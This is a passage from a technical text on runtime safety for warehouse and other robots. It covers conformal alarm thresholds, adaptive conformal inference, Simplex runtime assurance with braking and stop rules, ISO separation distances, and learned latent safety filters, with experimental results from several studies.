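where sₜ is the monitor's score at time t, μₜ is its usual value at that point in a good run, and wₜ is how much it usually varies. The engineer computes R for each calibration run and takes the conformal threshold K from those values. The robot then raises an alarm whenever sₜ exceeds μₜ + K·wₜ. A new good run stays under this line for its whole length with probability 1 − α. The engineer must estimate μ and w from other runs, because using the calibration runs would make them unlike the new run.

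Researchers call the result a functional or time-varying band. Suppose the arm's score is normally about 0.2 during travel, with a variation of 0.05, and about 0.5 during a grasp, with a variation of 0.1. If K is 3, the alarm threshold is 0.35 during travel and 0.8 during a grasp. A score of 0.6 sets off an alarm during travel but not during a grasp. A constant threshold of 0.8 would miss the problem during travel.

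The FAIL-Detect monitors of Xu and colleagues use bands of this kind. Agia describes a simpler alternative for STAC, which adds up the disagreement between successive plans. The running total can't fall, so its final value is also its highest, and a threshold set from the final totals of successful runs limits false alarms throughout a run. But alarms can come late, because a failing run needs time to build up a larger total than almost any complete successful run. In simulated tests by Xu and colleagues, STAC was the slowest method in nearly all cases, and its alarms came after the average successful run would have finished.

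### A threshold that adapts

Conditions in a warehouse rarely stay the same for long, because gripper pads wear, lamps age and suppliers change their packaging. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with such changes by adjusting the threshold after every result. Applied to false alarms, their update after each good run is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

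Here α is the target rate, αₜ is the rate used to pick the threshold for run t, and γ is the step size. errₜ is 1 if the good run set off an alarm and 0 otherwise.

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005. With that step size and a 5% target, a false alarm lowers αₜ by 0.00475, which raises the threshold. A good pick without an alarm raises αₜ by 0.00025. It therefore takes 19 good picks without an alarm to offset one false alarm, so αₜ holds steady only if one good pick in 20 sets off an alarm.

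They proved that after T runs, the difference between the observed error rate and the target is at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting value. If αₜ falls below zero the threshold becomes infinite, no alarm can occur, and the update pushes αₜ back up. The reverse happens above one. Because αₜ can never stray more than γ outside the range from zero to one, the sum of all the updates is limited, and so is the gap between the observed rate and the target. The proof needs no assumption about the data, so it holds even if conditions change constantly.

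The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. For the picking arm, the observed false-alarm rate can exceed the target by up to 191/T after T good picks. That limit is almost 20 percentage points after one shift of 970 good picks, and it takes about 20 shifts to fall to one point. A step size of 0.05 would cut the one-shift limit to about two points, but a single false alarm would then move αₜ from 0.05 to 0.0025 and raise the threshold sharply.

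In practice the method can do much better than its worst case. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks, with a 10% error target. Its error rate stayed close to the target over two-year windows, while a method without the update missed it badly on Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds limits on the error over shorter periods. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises past residuals as new data arrives, and keeps the long-run guarantee because it updates αₜ in the same way.

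But the update can be dangerous for a robot. If αₜ starts at 0.05, eleven false alarms in a row push it below zero, and the monitor then raises no alarms until αₜ recovers. Suppose a new kind of packaging raises the scores of good picks and is also harder to grip. The resulting false alarms cause the update to raise the threshold just as failures become more common. A cap on the threshold would prevent this, but the long-run guarantee would no longer apply.

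The warehouse must also know which alarms were false, but once a person has taken over, nobody can see whether the arm would have succeeded. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) avoids this problem by applying the update to a world model's prediction errors, which the next camera image reveals whatever the robot does.

### Missed failures and uneven error rates

A threshold calibrated on successful runs limits false alarms but not missed failures. Even a monitor that produced random numbers would meet a 5% false-alarm target, but it would catch only 5% of failures. A shift with that monitor would cost about 1,260 dollars, more than a shift with no monitor.

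The warehouse can limit missed failures by applying the same ranking argument to failed runs. With 30 recorded failures, an alarm that sounds at or above the third-lowest score would miss 3 in 31 new failures on average, or 9.7%. But that threshold may be low enough to interrupt a large share of good picks. A weak monitor may have no threshold that meets both targets, as happened in half of VLA-TuG's test rounds.

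An average guarantee can also hide a high error rate on one kind of item. Suppose 900 of the 970 good picks are cartons and 70 are pouches. If the monitor raises false alarms on 2% of the cartons and 43% of the pouches, the overall rate is just under 5%. The operator would soon learn to ignore alarms about pouches, which are the items most likely to slip.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a separate threshold for each group fixes this, as long as each group has enough calibration runs. For a 5% target, that means at least 19 successful picks of every kind of item. The warehouse could also set a different target for each group, allowing a higher false-alarm rate for picks beside the glass, where L is large.

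Splitting the data further eventually stops working. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee the error rate at every exact value of a continuous quantity, such as an item's weight, and be informative for every possible distribution of data. A monitor with that guarantee and a 5% target could raise an alarm at most 5% of the time, even at the highest possible score.

### New tasks and the robot's own responses

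A new task can make past runs useless as a guide to future ones. Xu and colleagues tested their bands on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and wiped up a spill. They then crumpled the towel before the folding task and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it. They also gave the robot a towel of a new colour for the spill. Most of the monitors became far too sensitive with bands from the original conditions, and some flagged nearly every successful run. In simulation, the original bands still worked after the researchers moved the camera up by 10 cm.

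Bands calibrated on successful runs in the new conditions worked better on the real robot, but someone had to collect those runs first. Xu and colleagues also question whether all the extra alarms were mistakes, since many of the successful runs in the new conditions were slow or jerky and should perhaps count as failures.

Tests on new tasks can make a threshold look better than it would be in use. Ma and colleagues calibrated FailureSpot's bands on successful runs of three tasks, applied them to seven others, and tried 15 values of α from 0.02 to 0.9. The early average alarm time they report comes from the α that gave the highest accuracy on those seven tasks, but a warehouse has to choose α before it sees the results.

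The robot's fallback actions can also make new runs unlike the calibration runs. Suppose a minor alarm makes the arm pause for two seconds on its way to an item. The arm then begins the grasp while the band is still at its travel threshold of 0.35, so a normal grasp score of 0.5 sets off a second alarm. The warehouse can prevent this by tying the band to the stage of the task instead of the clock, and by including runs with pauses and slow movements in the calibration set.

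Recalibration can cause a slower version of the same problem. Suppose the warehouse resets its threshold every week to the 95th percentile of scores from picks that the arm finished without an alarm. Those scores all lie below the old threshold, so the new one is lower. If the arm and the items stay the same, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 40% after ten resets, and the monitor loses nearly all its benefit.

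To avoid this, the warehouse can choose some picks at random and record their alarms without acting on them. At the average costs above, 50 such picks a shift would cost about 45 dollars in extra failures. They would provide a few failures for estimating p and about 48 new scores from successful picks, enough to replace the set of 99 in just over two shifts. For picks beside the glass, the warehouse should use plastic jars to collect these recordings.

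## Slowing, stopping and switching to a simpler controller

A robot with a simpler backup controller needs a rule for when the backup must take over from the learned model.

Fighter aircraft already use runtime assurance, an architecture in which a trusted monitor can override an untrusted controller during operation. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to introduce the architecture. The untrusted controller in this case was the pilot, but it could also be a robot foundation model.

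### How Simplex works

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article. It repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The untrusted controller proposes an action. For the picking arm, this is the WAM.
2. A backup controller computes its own action. Its designers have proved beforehand that it keeps the robot safe from a certain set of states, called the recoverable region.
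3. A monitor predicts where the proposed action would take the robot and checks whether that state is still in the recoverable region.
4. A switch sends the proposed action to the motors if the check succeeds, and the backup's action if it fails.

The proof doesn't depend on the untrusted controller, so the warehouse can update the WAM without redoing the proof. This makes Simplex attractive for models that change often and are too large to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) uses Simplex as the run-time layer of its plan for vehicles and robots that contain such models.

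The picking arm's backup can be very simple: brake along the present path at 5 m/s², then hold still.

### Why a correct alarm can come too late

The monitor has to switch controllers while the robot is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which some controller can still prevent a failure. Recoverable states are only some of the states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything but which no controller can stop in time.

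For a backup that only brakes, the region is easy to work out. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use the standard braking distance

d = v² / (2a)

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. The robot is recoverable if d is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle. At 1 m/s, the picking arm needs 10 cm. If the monitor switches when the gripper is 12 cm from a jar, the arm stops 2 cm short. If it switches at 8 cm, the alarm is just as correct, but the gripper hits the jar at 0.45 m/s.

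The monitor also needs a margin because it checks only at intervals. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, switches to the backup if any possible action could take the robot out of the safe region within two checking periods. Two periods leave time for the next check and for the backup to run at least once. The picking arm checks every 67 milliseconds. If its top speed is 1 m/s, it can cover 13 cm in two periods, so the monitor must switch at 23 cm instead of 10 cm.

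An arm that brakes 23 cm from every jar could never set a bottle down beside one. A hard speed limit near the shelf solves this by making the worst case milder. With a limit of 7 cm/s, the same rule requires only 1 cm of clearance.

Switching to a backup controller may not prevent a crash if the backup starts too late. Desai and colleagues simulated a surveillance drone for 104 hours. Backup controllers took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times. In all 34 crashes, the monitor had switched to the backup, but the computer did not run it soon enough for the drone to recover. They expect an operating system with guaranteed timing to prevent these crashes. Until someone tests that, the simulation is better evidence for the switching rule than for the whole system.

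Switching early slows the robot down. In another of their tests, the drone flew a route in 10 seconds with the untrusted controller, which could hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the backup alone and 14 seconds with Simplex choosing between the two. Needless takeovers also annoy people. To develop the F-16 system, engineers had pilots fly at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the engineers decided that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

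### The time budget

Every delay between an event and the start of braking adds to the stopping distance, which becomes

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where t is the total delay. At 1 m/s, the 0.015-second FFDC check of Wang and colleagues adds 1.5 cm to the arm's 10 cm of braking, while the 1.9-second rival method adds 1.9 metres.

| Speed | Braking alone | With a 0.015 s check | With a 1.9 s check |
|---|---|---|---|
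| 1 m/s | 10 cm | 11.5 cm | 200 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 2.5 cm | 3.3 cm | 98 cm |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.6 cm | 1.0 cm | 48 cm |

Halving the arm's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter but only halves the distance it travels before braking starts. Slowing down therefore compensates poorly for a slow monitor. With 5 cm of clearance, the arm could move at 64 cm/s with the fast check and at 2.6 cm/s with the slow one.

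The total delay is longer than the computation time. At 1 m/s, an image that is already 0.2 seconds old adds another 20 cm of travel, and the arm also keeps moving until the next check runs and the brakes respond. The clearance check near the jars should therefore use the joint sensors, which update far more often than the camera model runs, and a stored map of where the jars stand.

A slow monitor can still help if a fast one gives it enough time. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) combines the two on drones. Twenty times a second, a small model compares the scene with recordings of normal flights. If the scene looks unusual, a large language model determines whether the anomaly matters and which fallback suits it. For as long as the language model might take, the drone follows a path from which it can either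 continue or reach its fallback areas. The picking arm could wait above the bin for a slow monitor, but it would have to get there before the decision became urgent.

### A robot that left its proven region

The recoverable region comes from a model of how the robot moves, and the real robot may move differently. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for a wheeled delivery robot in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. The robot had to stay within one metre of a planned path, as it would on a pavement. Its backup controller steers towards a point further along the path and slows down for bends. They used two versions of this controller, alone and together, and computing the recoverable region for one of them took about 100 minutes on a laptop.

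They then made the main controller turn the wrong way at random moments. The monitor predicted where the robot would be if it kept following the proposed command for a set look-ahead time, and switched to the backup controller if the backup could not recover from there. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, a look-ahead of 0.05 seconds was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. The table shows the real robot's results, summed over three path curvatures and the three choices of backup.

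| Look-ahead | Takeovers | Times the robot broke the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The equations left out wheel slip, slow motors and limits on acceleration, so the robot was often outside the recoverable region by the time the monitor switched controllers. A longer look-ahead compensated for this, but the researchers found the right length by trial and error, and the proof does not cover this adjustment. Seventy takeovers without a violation are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 4%.

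All three violations at 0.5 seconds occurred when both backups were available. In the cases Jäger and colleagues examined, the robot had gone straight to the faster backup, which can recover from fewer states. Adding a backup therefore also adds the risk of choosing the wrong one.

In the final test, a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person controlled the robot on an urban track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. Over three runs the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path, and the backup took over about once per run, for roughly a second. The monitor took 0.03 milliseconds on average to decide, and 4.1 milliseconds at worst. Checking a robot's position on a path thus takes very little computing time compared with checking a foundation model's predictions.

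### Filters that alter the action gradually

Simplex replaces the whole action or none of it. A safety filter based on a control barrier function changes the proposed action as little as possible. It uses a function h of the robot's state x that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and at every step it solves

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ·h(x)

Here u_des is the proposed action, u is the action the robot will carry out, ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a constant. The constraint lets the robot approach the edge, but more and more slowly as it gets closer.

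For the picking arm, h can be the distance from the gripper to the nearest jar. With γ at 2 per second, the arm may approach a jar at 1 m/s from 50 cm away, at 50 cm/s from 25 cm, and at 10 cm/s from 5 cm. If the WAM commands 80 cm/s towards the jar from 25 cm away, the filter reduces that to 50 cm/s and does not change any sideways motion. This never requires braking at more than 2 m/s², which is well below the arm's limit of 5 m/s².

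Hobbs and colleagues recommend such filters because they intervene smoothly. Jäger and colleagues chose Simplex because the filter's optimisation may have no solution or finish late, and because noise near the edge can turn the constraint on and off rapidly. These concerns are reasonable, but Jäger and colleagues tested only Simplex on their robot, so their results do not show which method works better. For an arm with fixed jars and a simple distance function, the optimisation is small and the filter is probably the better choice. Its designers still have to confirm that the motors can always deliver the action it selects.

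A third option is to blend the two controllers' actions, giving the backup more weight as danger increases. However, the average of two safe actions can be unsafe. If the WAM would steer the gripper to the left of a jar and the backup would steer it to the right, an equal blend drives the gripper into the jar.

### Checking the backup while the robot runs

Proving in advance that a backup controller works is hard if it does more than brake. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids the need for that proof. At each step, the backup proposes a complete plan that begins with the untrusted controller's next action and ends in a state where the robot can stay indefinitely. A monitor simulates the plan and, if it is safe throughout, stores it and lets the robot carry out the first action. If the plan is unsafe or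 the simulation takes too long, the robot continues with the last plan that passed.

The robot always has a safe plan stored if it started with one and the monitor accepts only safe plans. This holds even if neither controller is reliable. In a simulation, neural networks flew 15 F-16s across a circle. Two collided without the monitor, but with it all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

This approach suits the picking arm's more complicated fallback, which is to carry an item round the shelf to the reject tray. The proof then depends on the simulation, which needs an accurate model of the arm and its surroundings.

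A monitor that uses a statistical test will sometimes approve an unsafe action, and a WAM that replans after each rejection gives it more chances to do so. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate that a monitor with a 5% chance of approving each unsafe proposal has about a 40% chance of approving at least one out of ten if its errors are independent, and a 5% chance if they always occur together. They show that the monitor can avoid this problem by fixing the whole set of permitted actions before it sees any proposal, and controlling the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. A limit on speed and position near the jars works this way, however often the WAM replans.

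### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the backup never returns control once it takes over. A warehouse arm that worked this way would need a restart after every alarm. But if the monitor returns control to the WAM as soon as its check succeeds again, the robot may chatter, switching rapidly between the two controllers. The backup slows the arm, the check succeeds, the WAM speeds the arm up towards the same shelf, and the check fails again. Chattering wears out motors and could shake a bottle loose.

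The usual remedy is hysteresis, a stricter condition for giving control back than for taking it away. SOTER returns control only when the robot is in an inner region where no action could lead to danger within two checking periods. The backup lands a drone when its battery charge may soon be too low for a safe landing, and the main controller gets control back only when the charge is above 85%. With both rules in place, the untrusted controllers still flew the simulated drone more than 96% of the time.

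Phan and colleagues offer two other conditions for returning control to the untrusted controller. The monitor can simulate that controller for a while and switch back if no new alarm would occur, or it can wait until the robot is a set distance from the switching boundary. The exact settings made little difference in their tests. Jäger and colleagues also found that varying their hysteresis threshold had little effect. A latched system keeps the backup controller running until a separate release condition is met, such as a person's approval.

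None of this stops the untrusted controller from making the same mistake again, so Neural Simplex also retrains it. The controller keeps proposing actions while the backup is in charge, and the system penalizes each proposal that would have led out of the recoverable region. Phan and colleagues tested the penalty separately on a simulated balancing pole. Controllers trained with it made no such proposals from 1,000 starting positions, while those trained on the backup's corrections made them in every run, probably because their training had never included the consequences of their own errors.

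Retraining a large WAM during a pick is not practical, so the warehouse should instead limit the number of attempts. If the backup has taken over twice on the same item, the arm should put the item in the reject tray or call a person.

### Keeping a distance from people

Jars stay where they are, but people walk towards the arm while it is braking. The 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066 therefore sets a minimum distance for robots that work near people, a method called speed and separation monitoring. With constant speeds, the formula is

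S = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C + Z

The person approaches at speed v_h during both the system's reaction time T_r and the robot's stopping time T_s. The robot moves at speed v_r during T_r and then covers the braking distance B. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in measuring both positions. If the system does not measure the person's speed, it must use 1.6 m/s for v_h.

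With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a total of 20 cm for C and Z, an arm moving at 1 m/s stops in 0.2 seconds, and the formula gives 0.48 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.88 metres. At half the speed it gives 0.60 metres, so the arm can slow down as someone approaches and stop only if they come closer. With a reaction time of 1.9 seconds, the full-speed distance would be 5.56 metres, mostly because of the person's movement. A dedicated sensor such as a laser scanner should therefore detect people, without any input from the WAM.

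### Controlled stops, power cuts and robots that cannot stop

A stop can mean several things. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three categories:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors at once. Brakes or friction bring the machine to rest, and nothing controls its path.
- Category 1 uses the motors to stop the machine, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 uses the motors to stop the machine and leaves the power on.

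An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. For an ordinary alarm near the glass, category 2 is usually better, because the arm stays on its path and keeps its grip. A suction gripper that loses power may drop its bottle among the jars.

For some robots, stopping is more dangerous than continuing to move. A humanoid balances by constantly adjusting its joints and taking steps, so it falls if its power goes off. Freezing its joints is not much safer. In a simple pendulum model, a humanoid walking at 1 m/s with its centre of mass 90 cm above the floor has to plant a foot about 30 cm ahead of its centre of mass to come to rest. Its backup controller must be able to take that step, and then stand, kneel or sit. Stopping can also be dangerous when a robot is holding a heavy load overhead, because the load can sink or slip while people are underneath. The backup should lower the load before stopping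 if the space below is clear. A delivery robot that stops in a doorway may be stable, but it blocks the exit during a fire.

The designer therefore has to choose an end state in which the robot can stay without harming anyone. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car stop at the side of the road and that a group of aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, fly in circles that do not cross.

Two alarms may also require opposite responses, as when backing away from a jar would move the arm towards a person. Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (*SOTER on ROS*, 2020) gave simulated delivery robots a fixed order of priority: first avoid collisions, then stay inside the permitted area, then protect the battery. They had to set this order by hand. At the warehouse, the robot should protect people first, then jars, then the item in the gripper.

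### What a simple controller cannot guarantee

The main objection to Simplex is that it protects against the wrong failures. Engineers have good equations for how an arm moves, so classical controllers can guarantee its speeds, positions and clearances. But engineers rarely have a verified model of how a pouch bursts, a liquid spills or a bottle slips. A verified braking controller addresses only one of the picking arm's failures, knocked jars, and only when the arm or a firmly gripped item hits them.

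The backup can itself cause drops and spills. Holding a half-kilogram bottle still between two fingers, with a friction coefficient of 0.3, takes a grip of 8.2 newtons. Braking sideways at 5 m/s² raises that to 9.2, so a grip of 8.5 newtons would hold during steady motion but fail during the emergency stop. In an open cup, the same braking would tilt the liquid's surface by about 27 degrees. Braking at 1 m/s² would tilt it by only 6 degrees, but an arm moving at 1 m/s would then need 50 cm to stop.

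The warehouse can solve part of this by capping the gripping force, requiring a firmer grip before fast motion, and braking more gently where there is room. But these limits still depend on properties such as friction and strength that the arm may not know. Wan and colleagues prove more generally that a monitor cannot be both reliable and useful if two situations look the same to it but require different decisions. For example, if sturdy and fragile cartons look identical, a monitor that allows a full-strength grip on 90% of the sturdy ones will also allow it on 90% of the fragile ones. A light test squeeze might tell them apart.

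*PIER* (2026) describes a system for handling cables. Before each stage, the software checks what the cameras show and records the reasons for allowing the action. The system has no verified backup controller, and the paper warns against treating these checks as runtime-assurance guarantees. Sinha and colleagues met the same problem with drones, since a landing site covered in burning debris is unsafe even though landing there breaks no limit on position or speed.

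The objection is right that the guarantee is limited in scope, but the guarantee is still useful. A broken jar costs the warehouse far more than an item dropped over the bin, so it makes sense to protect the jars with the strongest method available. The proof also assumes that the software knows where the jars are. They stand in a fixed row, so the warehouse can measure their positions once instead of relying on the WAM's cameras, as long as someone updates the map when a jar moves. For slips, spills and crushed goods, the warehouse has to rely on statistical alarms and gentle handling, or on a filter that uses a learned world model to predict the physics, without the proof.

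## Safety filters that reason inside the learned model

People can see in a camera image that a pouch has spilled, a stack of boxes has toppled or a paper bag has torn, even though no one has practical equations for these events. A world model can learn from recordings what tends to come before them. A latent safety filter combines people's judgments of failure with the world model, checking each proposed action by predicting its consequences in the model's latent states. Like Simplex, it has a monitor, a switch and a backup, but its recoverable region is learned rather than proven.

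The filter depends on the kind of prediction it is meant to guard against. Engineers accept this because a braking controller does not prevent spills, and a detector that recognises spills raises its alarm too late.

### A value for the worst moment ahead

Most later filters build on LatentSafe, which Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) presented in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. LatentSafe starts with a classifier ℓ, trained on images that people have labelled, which maps a latent state z to a positive number if the scene is acceptable and a negative number if a failure is visible.

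The classifier cannot tell when a failure has become unavoidable. If a robot yanks an open bag of sweets up by its closed end, there is a moment when nothing has fallen out but no movement can prevent the spill. LatentSafe finds such states with reachability analysis, a method for working out from which states a robot can still avoid failure. It trains a value function V that satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) }

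where z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after an action, and the maximum runs over all possible actions. V(z) is the lowest classifier score the robot will reach if it responds as well as it can from now on.

Suppose the picking arm has jerked a half-open pouch upwards. Nothing has spilled, so ℓ is 0.8. The model predicts a next state with a value of −0.5 if the arm carries on, −0.2 if it brakes and 0.1 if it tilts the pouch back. The highest of these is 0.1, so V is 0.1 and the arm can still prevent the spill. A moment later, the highest value might be −0.1. V would then be negative even though ℓ was still positive, and the arm could no longer prevent the spill.

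At each step, the filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If that state's value is above a small threshold δ, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a safety policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest value.

A latent state has hundreds or thousands of numbers, too many to compute V exactly. Nakamura and colleagues approximate V and the safety policy by reinforcement learning on short imagined runs inside the world model, each starting from a recorded observation. The training needs no further real spills, but the recordings must already contain some, because the filter can prevent only failures that the world model can predict.

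### Blocks and sweets

In simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others. It was allowed to push and tilt those two but not knock them over. Without a filter, it toppled a block in 36% of 50 runs. With LatentSafe, it toppled one in 20% and completed the task in the rest. In one recorded sequence, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier reacted only at step 28, when they had fallen.

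The researchers tested the filter on a real robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. They recorded 1,300 runs, and the arm spilled sweets in 150 of them. They trained one controller on demonstrations that gripped the bag by the wrong end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved only one sweet each. A well-trained controller dropped one sweet in 15 runs without the filter and one in 15 with it, so the filter did little to hinder a controller that was already safe.

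Nakamura and colleagues then replayed a lift known to cause a spill, using bags that were not in the training data. The filter still prevented spills when only the appearance changed, with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose stiffer bags also move differently, because the world model's training data had no recordings of that movement. The picking arm would have the same problem with the slick refill pouch.

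LatentSafe also needs a new value function for each new kind of failure. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) aims for filters that take the constraint as an instruction, and *CrossSafe* (2026) aims for filters that work across different robot bodies.

### Treating unfamiliar transitions as failures

A world model can wrongly predict a familiar, safe scene when a robot is heading into a danger absent from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give an example in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They trained a model on images of a simulated car that never entered one forbidden area. When they used the model to predict the car driving into that area, the car jumped to a safe position in the next predicted image. A value function trained on such predictions treats the forbidden area as harmless.

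Their filter, UNISafe, adds uncertainty to the definition of failure. Several small networks predict the next latent state, and the filter measures their disagreement u after removing the scatter that each network predicts on its own. It then replaces the classifier's score with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold set by conformal prediction on familiar runs. If u exceeds ε, the score is negative, just as it would be after a spill. The filter therefore steers away from states that would force the robot into unfamiliar territory, as well as from the unfamiliar territory itself. It scores the transition rather than the predicted state because, as with latent drift, a wrong prediction can look entirely familiar.

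Seo and colleagues tested the filters on a simulated arm that pulled the middle block from a stack of three, using one policy trained by reinforcement learning and one trained to imitate demonstrations. The table gives the share of runs with each outcome. Some totals differ slightly from 100% because of rounding.

| Policy | Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
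| Reinforcement learning | LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Imitation | None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| Imitation | LatentSafe | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| Imitation | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

LatentSafe made the imitation policy worse, which shows that a filter with a poor model can cause failures. UNISafe had the fewest failures with both policies, but left more than a quarter of the imitation policy's runs unfinished. With the reinforcement-learning policy, a version of UNISafe that did not separate the two kinds of uncertainty had about the same failure rate (18%) but left 28% of runs unfinished, compared with 8% for UNISafe itself.

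In Wang's arena experiment, by contrast, penalising uncertainty did not reduce collisions. This is probably because Wang's planner used uncertainty in place of any measure of harm, whereas UNISafe adds uncertainty to a classifier trained on real failures.

The uncertainty term is most useful when recordings of failures are scarce. When trained without recordings of unsafe driving on a simulated car, UNISafe classified states as safe or unsafe with 84% balanced accuracy, while LatentSafe scored 50%, which is no better than guessing. Both reached 97% when 500 random runs were added to the training data.

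### Checking the value function against itself

UNISafe fixes its threshold before the robot starts work. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes ACoFi, which adjusts the switching threshold during operation. Before each action, the value function estimates how safe the result will be. After the next image arrives, ACoFi computes a new estimate from the state the robot reached. If the first estimate was 0.5 and the second is 0.2, the first was 0.3 too high. ACoFi records these errors and uses adaptive conformal inference to raise the threshold when they grow.

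In the main test, a simulated car used camera images to drive to a series of goals among obstacles. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Steps judged unsafe | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, strictest setting | 20 | 0.8 |

Huriot and colleagues consider this a good tradeoff because the car reached nearly as many goals with ACoFi as with the fixed threshold. However, with either filter, the car reached less than a quarter as many goals as it did without one. The safety policy controlled the car for over 40% of the steps.

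The count of unsafe steps also comes from the learned value function, not from actual collisions, so a dangerous state wrongly rated as safe would have improved the score. ACoFi's threshold has the same weakness, since a value function trained inside a wrong world model can be self-consistent and still wrong about the robot.

### Assuming the worst state within the observed error

Cao and Bansal adapt the filter using the prediction residual between latent states, which depends on what the cameras record. Adaptive conformal inference turns the recent residuals into a radius q. The filter then replaces the value of the next predicted state ẑ with the lowest value anywhere within that radius:

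V̄(ẑ) = min V(z), over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ min(q, q_max)

The cap q_max comes from calibration runs and limits how far the search can go from the prediction. At the start of a run the filter has no recent errors to use, so it begins at the cap, where it is most cautious.

Suppose the switching threshold is 0.2 and the model predicts that a pouch will be upright in the gripper after the next step, a state with a value of 0.6. If recent predictions have been accurate, the radius is small, the lowest value within it might be 0.5, and the arm continues. If the pouch has been slipping more than predicted, the radius grows and might include a state with a value of 0.1, in which the pouch hangs by one corner, so the safety policy takes over.

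With the search, the filter took about 40 milliseconds per step on a desktop graphics card, compared with 17 or 18 for the other three filters. The picking arm has 67 milliseconds per step, so the method would fit if the WAM did not need the same processor.

### The car on a slippery patch

Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 simulated runs of a car, then added a slippery patch in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. In their example run, the car entered the patch at the tenth step and headed towards an obstacle, and none of the existing filters prevented the crash.

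UNISafe's ensemble disagreement stayed below its threshold until the collision. Across the whole arena, disagreement was no higher inside the patch than outside it. The networks had all learned the car's normal speed from the same recordings, so they made the same wrong prediction. As with the shelf that had an invisible film on it, adding more networks would not have helped.

ACoFi's error score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch. Each new estimate was at least as high as the one before, so the value function appeared to be working well and the threshold did not rise.

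The distance between predicted and observed latent states rose sharply as soon as the car sped up. The radius grew, the lowest value within it dropped, and the safety policy steered the car clear. The filter avoided the crash by acting as if the car might already be in a worse position than predicted. The value function still assumed normal speed after the next step, so the filter had not learned that the patch was slippery.

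### The vase and the tomato

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which failed. Cao and Bansal tested the filters with the model's ordinary errors, then created larger errors by changing the length of its time step or giving it images that were two or four steps old.

With ordinary errors, Cao and Bansal's method had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. In an example run, LatentSafe intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover, while Cao and Bansal's filter acted earlier. With the larger errors, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often did not finish the task, because it kept classifying the scene as unfamiliar and handing control to the safety policy until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's method had the highest success rate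 and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi. It left more runs unfinished than it had with ordinary errors, because the task policy had never learned to resume after an interruption.

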